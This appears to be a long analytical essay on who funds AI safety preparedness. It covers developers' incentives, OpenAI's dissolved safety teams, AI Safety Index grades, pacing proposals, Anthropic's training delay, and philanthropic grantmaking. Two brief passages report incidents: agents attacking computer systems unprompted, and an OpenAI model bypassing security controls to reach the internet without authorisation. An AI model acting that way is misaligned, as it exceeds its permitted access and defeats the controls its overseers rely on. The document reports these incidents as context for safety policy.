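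Cunningham and colleagues don't model who would pay for any of this. But a developer would receive the higher returns and bear few of the wider costs, so its incentives would probably differ most from society's when preparation mattered most.

### What a company would pay for anyway

Competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change its effect. Reliability is the clearest example, since a bank that lets an AI system move money will pay more for one that follows instructions. Research on making models follow instructions can therefore earn back its cost, which contradicts the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that every precaution slows a team down.

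Shavell's textbook, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024), treats accidents that hurt a firm's customers separately from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers who hear that a model leaks private data can protect themselves by switching to another company. Someone who catches an engineered disease can't do this, because they never had a contract with the developer whose model helped to design it.

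A good reputation may also attract cautious buyers, such as governments, and researchers who don't want to work on something dangerous. This incentive is plausible, but it rewards safety work that outsiders can see, and a glossy report may impress them as much as a thorough investigation. Public hostility can be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

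Growth could also strengthen developers' incentives. If the developer in the earlier example had $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, it would bear 10% of a $10 trillion loss. The $1 billion measure would then save it $2 billion, so it would buy the measure without a new law. Fines, compulsory insurance and clear standards of care could have a similar effect on smaller companies.

We would therefore expect developers to need little prompting to fund work that improves their products or protects their property, such as making models reliable, guarding them against theft, and blocking the misuse most likely to lead to a lawsuit or a ban. They would probably also fund some research on controlling far more advanced AI, because a disaster would ruin them too and the methods may help with current products. But they would spend too little on it, since rivals can use whatever they publish and most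 of the people it protects will never pay them.

AI developers have almost no commercial reason to pay for disease surveillance, protective equipment or retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. Some preparation would cost them money if it succeeded. Legal protection for digital minds might limit what a developer can sell, and rules against concentration of power might limit how large it can become. A company that cared only about profit would refuse to fund such work, and might lobby against it.

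## What AI companies have promised and done

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment research team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise is a good test of the economic models' prediction that companies will spend too little on controlling far more advanced AI.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI gave the team until mid-2027 to work out how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system about as good at safety research as a human, then run it at very large scale. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model trained a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. OpenAI also offered outside researchers $10 million in grants.

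Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for about ten months, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

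The promise was hard to check even while the team existed. OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total grew tenfold over four years, the team's share would fall to 2% without OpenAI breaking its promise. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule, so in early 2024 it could have said that most of the chips were still to come, though that defence became much weaker once it closed the team.

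Fear of a rival only partly explains this case. Leike complained that safety came second to "shiny products", which suggests that the team lost chips to projects that would bring in revenue. A company without competitors might have made the same choice, though perhaps with less hurry.

### Who took over the work

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also wrote that whether everyone was on track to be ready in time was a different question, but people tend to leave this out when they quote him.

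The team's economists went to work for OpenAI's chief economist, and some of its other projects moved to a small new team called Mission Alignment. OpenAI disbanded that team too, in February 2026. That month it also hired someone from Anthropic as head of preparedness, a job that mainly involves dealing with severe dangers from OpenAI's own models.

OpenAI has continued safety research in its ordinary research groups since closing the named teams, and Olson counted around 200 safety staff there in March. It is less clear that anyone at the company took over work on Brundage's question about the rest of the world, although the OpenAI Foundation now funds some outside work on it.

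In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that staff now write a "safety case" before any large reinforcement-learning run that they expect to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a step is safe enough to take. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman explained that older safety frameworks dealt mostly with releasing finished models and too little with developing them. The requirement may survive a reorganisation better than a team does, but it can protect people only if someone has the authority to reject a safety case and stop the run.

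### Grading every company on the same list

Cases like these are a biased sample. The press is more likely to report a senior researcher's resignation in protest than a promise kept. Companies announce the sacrifices they make but say little about those they decided against. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, so some bad cases are probably missing. Looking for broken promises also misses companies that made none.

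One remedy is to list the promises first and then check all of them. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues did this for 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They scored the companies using public information. The average was about 50% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a broader list of 37 indicators in six categories. The institute is a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it isn't neutral, but seven outside reviewers graded the nine companies. They relied largely on public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey of the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One category, existential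 safety, covers preparations for keeping advanced AI under control.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade and score, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | F |
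| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D in the previous edition, so the top grade had improved very slightly. The reviewers gave the companies credit for studying how models work internally, monitoring models' written reasoning, and making some preparations for a loss of control.

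Small changes in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, so its lower grade may reflect a small change in the reviewers' marks. The low grades for existential safety are also hard to interpret, because nobody yet knows how to control superintelligent AI. A company could work hard on the problem and still have no plan that deserves an A.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The other four did not, and three of them received an F overall. When the institute published its summer 2025 edition, Google DeepMind objected that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. This is a fair complaint about any grade based on public documents, because such grades leave out work that companies do in private.

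The same method can give too high a grade to a company that publishes a lot, because ten of the indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models behave in use. The reviewers' opinions may also affect the grades. One reviewer initiated the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A strict reviewer would probably lower every company's grade, which would affect the ranking less than the overall level of the grades.

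### Proposals to slow down

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

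In July, 1,386 people who worked at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described the same obstacle, which was intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

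1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
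3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He gave no figure for how fast progress should be, so the only firm promise in his pacing proposal was about evaluators. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by late November.

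Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two days later he went further by saying that companies should not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before giving the public reason for confidence. He accepted that pacing has real drawbacks but insisted that it does not mean stopping.

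Elon Musk responded, "Dario is right". Musk's AI company, which rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, had received an F for existential safety two months earlier. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported the proposal, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Their reactions fit their commercial interests fairly well. Each developer would lose little ground to its rivals in a slowdown that binds them all, but the slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

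OpenAI slowed down twice. In August it said it would develop its Astra model more slowly because of cybersecurity concerns. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI gave something up both times, but the second delay was a response to an incident, not a precaution.

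At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, saying the accord favoured steps similar to his plan for evaluators.

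On 30 November, OpenAI published its own principles, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a bit harsh, because a duty to show that safeguards work could stop a project. But until someone sets the thresholds and decides who judges the safeguards, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has kept to the limits.

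### Anthropic's delay

On the same day, Amodei announced more definite steps at Anthropic. He described them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | Terms | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in training | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January at the earliest | Only evaluators or employees can see when it starts |
| Pause in releases | No general release of new frontier models until the filters that detect misuse improve | A release is public, but Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough |
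| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research to make future models more capable | Evaluators would need records of how staff use the model |
| Transfer of staff | More than 100 people move from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved | Evaluators could compare staff lists |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026) reported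 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause in releases covers new advanced models, so customers can keep using the existing ones.

The transfer of staff may prove to be the most important step. Moving 100 people would increase Olson's count of safety staff across four companies by more than a quarter. Those moving include several people who led Anthropic's work on capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the first group will stay in its new work indefinitely, whereas the delay in training could end in weeks.

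Outsiders have some reason to be suspicious. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic let them publish the original training schedule.

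Anthropic was also under pressure. Its shares had started trading less than two weeks earlier, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. When Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose about 7%. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

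### How much time the steps buy

The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps 5–7% of the delay, according to forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models rapid AI progress. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, but thinks the forecasters' model slightly underestimates it.

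The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. The first two columns of estimates below are Lifland's medians, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Rule, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
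|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait gains 37 days, about 2.6 times its length. The gain is no larger because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently support Lifland's.

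In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer almost indescribably small. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from critical levels of ability, so 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Even the longer wait would add only about a third of a year.

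Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. That is longer than the American lead over China, so waiting that long would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

These estimates measure when dangerous AI arrives but leave out what Anthropic does with the time. If the company uses six weeks to make a model much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than that of a two- or three-day delay. Anthropic's own systems had many security problems, and Parekh lists more than 18,000 that the company found and fixed, many with its own models' help.

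### Money for and against AI rules

Some of the industry's money goes toward influencing whether governments require preparation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman gave as an individual, and a year later he co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence.

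Other companies have spent in their own names. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That month, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on electing state politicians friendly to the AI industry. Ordinary lobbying costs less. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government, and Meta spent about $26 million. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, not just AI.

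Anthropic's single donation was nearly twice as large as the companies' joint AI Safety Fund, and Leading the Future's first $100 million was almost ten times as large. Companies and their leaders can evidently find money quickly when they think a law will affect them.

Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and by mid-October, AI safety groups had become a major source of election money, as Hashim and Irwin describe. Leading the Future may still have had money, but the lack of new donations suggests that donors saw less point in fighting regulation that voters wanted.

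Spending in favour of rules can also serve a company's interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small rivals. But compliance would still be easier for a company that already has safety teams and evaluators than for one that would have to build them.

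### Held back by competition, or ahead of everyone else

Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that competition holds back preparation. In February it gave up a promise because rivals might not match it. In November it adopted a 14-day waiting period, although it wants the law to require at least 60 days. Its willingness to wait longer if everyone else does is much what the race models predict.

Yet Anthropic also delayed training on its own in November, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition was at least as intense as in February. Pressure from staff, protesters and politicians had grown, and there was more evidence that AI agents could do serious harm.

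The wide range of grades in the AI Safety Index also needs an explanation besides competition, which all nine companies face. Companies that are behind may take more risks, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for weak teams. But rich companies can afford to hire more people to write policies and answer surveys, and their customers may demand more of them.

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

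The strongest evidence that companies now prepare more than outsiders do concerns the dangers of their own models. Anthropic gave evaluators access and held back a training run when no American law required either, and its chief executive was asking for the government to have the power to block his own company's models. But the law requires so little that exceeding it is a low standard. Developers also learn what their models can do months before anyone else, so we would expect them to act first.

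Anthropic may be doing more than any government about the theft and misuse of its models, but still be doing less than society would want from a company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe. The November steps do almost nothing for a hospital with weak cyber defences or a worker who loses a job to AI.

If another company releases a clearly better model before January and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its security, Anthropic will have to choose between ending the delay anyway and extending it and falling further behind. That choice would be a better test of how far competition limits these efforts.

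## How research on preparedness is funded

AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for research on digital minds, space law or concentration of power, so the institutes that study these problems depend mostly on donations. Most of the money comes from very few people. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving made 72% of the recorded grants in 2025 and expects to make 54% in 2026. Coefficient Giving in turn relies on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures.

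A research institute can answer an open call, ask a past funder for more money, or wait for a funder to approach it. A grantmaker then looks into the plan and the people behind it, and recommends how much to give. Coefficient Giving has permanent grantmakers, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people who already know the field to do this work for a month or two.

When one funder is this large, an institute that it turns down may find no other funder. A donor can also lose interest in a whole subject, as Good Ventures did in 2024 when it stopped funding work on digital minds and some other subjects. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the staff of its charitable arm resigned, warning that they probably could not honour many of their grants. They had committed about $160 million in less than a year.

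### Three institutes

Forethought is an independent nonprofit with about eight people. It asked donors for $3.9 million in 2025, which suggests it was short of money, but it also competes for a small number of researchers. Tom Davidson, one of its best-known researchers, came from Coefficient Giving, which lost three of its longest-serving AI strategists in 2025. Berger was glad that other organizations were now doing such work and said Coefficient Giving could fund some of it. But he also wanted more in-house researchers, because turning a good theoretical paper into a plan for spending money takes much more work.

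The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, started with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in every subject. The trust's money came originally from a soap business, so the centre did not depend on anyone with a stake in AI. The grant let the centre plan a decade ahead, but it averaged about £1 million a year however fast AI advanced. The centre also studies the ethics, history and culture of AI, and a general research charity may well prefer that breadth.

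The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it grew from a handful of researchers to several dozen people. In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) promised it £13.3 million, the largest gift in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Two years later the faculty, which housed the institute, stopped it from raising money and hiring. The faculty later decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

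A lack of money clearly did not limit the institute in its last years. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its life, blamed its troubles on a clash between a fast-moving institute and the university's slow rules. He recalled that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. This is the institute's side of the story, and Oxford has said little in public. An old racist email of Bostrom's came to light in January 2023 and probably made matters worse, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

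### A billion dollars and too few people to spend it

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who oversees grants on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, appealed for more people to become grantmakers there. He expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI grants that year, and dozens of other philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money was held up because very few advisers were available to find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

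Muehlhauser's colleagues still answered applications and renewed old grants, but they were spending more time than before deciding what work was missing, finding people to found organisations to do it, and helping them start. They had closed an open call for proposals to free up staff. Muehlhauser wanted dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking whether countries keep an agreement on AI.

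The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study dangerous behaviour and abilities in AI models, MATS trains safety researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away millions after a month or two of fairly common-sense investigation. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

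Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations, but gave several reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It may want a second funder so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving, and other donors' money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
- Coefficient Giving funded it recently and cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.
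- It is in the queue, and nobody has time to look at it soon.

He added that most of the new staff on his team would work on strategy and on finding founders, which takes far more time than judging applications.

Alexander and Muehlhauser can both be right. Alexander's five grants would total $50 million, or 5% of the $1 billion expected for the year, so they would leave most of the money available. But Muehlhauser concedes in his last two reasons that good organisations wait because funders are busy, and a quick grant based on partial knowledge may be better than a careful one a year later. Coefficient Giving has shown it can move faster. Its technical safety team published a detailed call for proposals in early 2025, changed how it approved grants, and gave $157 million that year in more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

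The shortage of grantmakers also depends on whom funders are willing to hire. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues had earlier said they needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six years' experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed because several of his hires had come more or less straight from university. But a team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. Another reader pointed out that those hires had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Berger noted that some experienced candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes.

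### What the shortage does to the claim of neglect

If existing funds are going unspent, another donation may achieve little, but someone who can run a new organisation, or judge whether others can, may achieve a great deal. The field could have ample funding and still have too few people working on the problem.

Adding grantmakers would soon run into a second limit, the number of people working in the field. If we roughly assume that each person costs $200,000 a year, one grantmaker's $30 million budget would pay for 150 people, about a seventh of everyone who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Ten new grantmakers who spent their budgets on salaries would therefore have to more than double the field. Spending on computing power requires fewer people, but it doesn't help much with drafting laws or persuading governments.

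Many people want to join the field. MATS takes around 100 trainees in each round and accepts 4–7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications a round. Many of these applicants may be unsuitable, and many probably apply more than once, but very likely some of those rejected could do useful work if there were more organisations to employ and train them.

How much money the field can spend well depends partly on earlier funding. The programme that became MATS was a student side project in 2019, when Coefficient Giving gave it a first grant of $250,000. Its first full round had five trainees and no permanent full-time staff. If funders had started ten such programmes then, the field could probably spend more money well today. A shortage of people in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that society was spending enough in 2019.

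Berger now faces the same trade-off, because founding an organisation takes more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than enlarging an existing one, but adds more capacity later. In March he warned that AI giving might therefore not rise dramatically in 2026, and said he would put longer-term growth first. The gap between Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 and the grants it had made public by mid-October is roughly what we would expect if a shortage of grantmakers were limiting its giving, but delays in publishing grants would produce the same gap.

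### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board and owns about a quarter of the company, is a new and very large funder. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, after the company had restructured, it had $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, more than any other American charity, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It granted only $7.6 million in 2024 (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026) and about $41 million in 2025.

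In March 2026, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The money would go to health research, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", which is the foundation's name for helping society to withstand the risks of AI. These are its main announcements since then:

| Month in 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
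|---|---|---|
| April | $100 million | Research on Alzheimer's disease |
| May | $250 million | Grants, partnerships and the foundation's own work on AI's economic effects |
| June | More than $130 million | AI resilience grants, which it was still finalising |
| September | More than $125 million | Open datasets for medical research |
| October | $50 million | 163 American community organisations |

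The total is about $655 million. A further $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services, which is closer to spreading AI than to preparing for its dangers. The OpenAI Foundation seems to have met its target early, at least in commitments. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

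The resilience grants, which clearly count as preparedness, make up a fifth of the announced total. Adding the economic programme brings the share to 58%. Research on Alzheimer's is well worth funding, but people would want a cure just as much if AI progress stopped. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies the medical datasets as a public good that no single institution has enough reason to pay for.

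Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, thinks the OpenAI Foundation is moving too slowly. A billion dollars is less than 1% of the foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to give away about 5% a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The group finds the pace odd because Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have something he would call AGI internally by the end of the year.

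Five per cent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion, more than four times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. At Muehlhauser's rate of $30–100 million per new grantmaker, the OpenAI Foundation would need 84 to 278 grantmakers to give that much. It hired its first full-time staff only in March. In August it described its team as "still small" and was advertising more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. It has been recruiting from the same few people as everyone else. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its health programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants.

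### Who pays the critics

Much of the other new money also comes from AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, led Anthropic's first big investment round, and Moskovitz took part in it. (Moskovitz has reportedly moved a large part of his stake into a nonprofit.)

A researcher who depends on a donor's money may hesitate to conclude that the donor's company should slow down, pay for the harm it causes or be broken up. A law that made OpenAI safer but less profitable, for example, could leave its foundation poorer. At the end of 2025, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have reduced the foundation's holdings by $1.67 billion, more than the foundation promised to give away in a year.

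In a 2017 review of earlier comparisons, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. It is reasonable to be similarly cautious about tests of AI models funded by the companies that make them. The finding is much less relevant to grants for protective equipment or disease detection, where OpenAI's products are not being tested.

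Some funders set terms that make it harder for a sponsor to suppress results. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants come without restrictions, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). In November, OpenAI itself promised $2 million to a research network on AI and children, whose teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

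They do less about which questions get funded. The foundation's resilience programme begins with biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people, as Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*. All four are worth funding, but none covers whether AI companies are becoming too powerful. Zaremba expects to add more areas. He also co-founded OpenAI, and when people with such ties run a foundation, they can find some subjects more natural to fund than others, even if they act in good faith.

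Independence also depends on who sits on the board. When Not For Private Gain published its September report, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter was also a director of the company, and the two newest ran businesses that were important OpenAI customers. Under its agreements with state attorneys general, OpenAI had until late October to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's centre for testing AI. He can observe the company's board but cannot vote. This is an improvement, though most of the directors still sit on both boards.

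Not For Private Gain also raises the possibility that OpenAI's foundation pays for things the company would have paid for anyway. A group of technology companies set up RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money, while OpenAI's share came from its foundation. If the company would otherwise have paid, the grant mainly saved its shareholders money.

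The best reply to all these worries is probably that an institute that refused every donor with a stake in AI would lose most of the field's large funders without gaining a less conflicted source of money. It could depend less on any one donor by taking smaller sums from donors with opposing interests, but it would then have to write more applications and reports. Public money would be a better counterweight to donors' interests.

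### Why universities and research councils do so little

Public funders do support some technical safety research. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning, partly funded by Coefficient Giving. Universities also do safety research with outside funding, and the California Institute of Technology and Morgan State University were among the latest recipients named by the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Work on wider kinds of preparation is harder to find. People usually offer four explanations, each with some evidence, mostly from other sciences.

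Research on preparedness doesn't fit within a single discipline. A study of legal protection for digital minds needs a lawyer, a philosopher and someone who knows how the models work, but no department is obliged to hire all three. In 2016, Lindell Bromham and colleagues examined more than 18,000 applications to the Australian Research Council and found that proposals combining more disciplines were less likely to be funded. The Future of Humanity Institute had a related difficulty, since a philosophy faculty oversaw researchers who worked on computer science and pandemics.

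Public grants are slow. The National Science Foundation aims to answer applicants within about six months. An economist who applied in February 2026 to study AI research assistants might have heard back in August. Over those months, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI research to leading about a quarter of it. Funders can choose to move faster. In 2020, a private scheme called Fast Grants promised Covid researchers a decision within 48 hours, and 64% of the recipients it surveyed said their work would not have happened without it. Recipients have reason to praise their funder, so the true figure may be lower.

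Preparedness research is also speculative, and reviewers tend to mark down unusual ideas. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 reviewers, who gave the most novel ones lower scores. A proposal on how to govern an economy run by AI would presumably do worse still, because it cannot offer pilot data. Some of this caution is sensible, since research councils answer to taxpayers and much speculative work turns out to be wrong.

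Pursuing novel research can put a young academic's career at risk. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) found that highly novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals. These papers were more likely than others to become heavily cited in the long run, but not within the first few years. A lecturer who needs a permanent job in five years cannot wait that long for recognition.

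Funding for economics research is starting to look different, mainly because of private money. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is only the initial sum for its economic programme. OpenAI also brings university economists onto its research team part-time, which gives them a close view of the company but makes them somewhat less independent of it.

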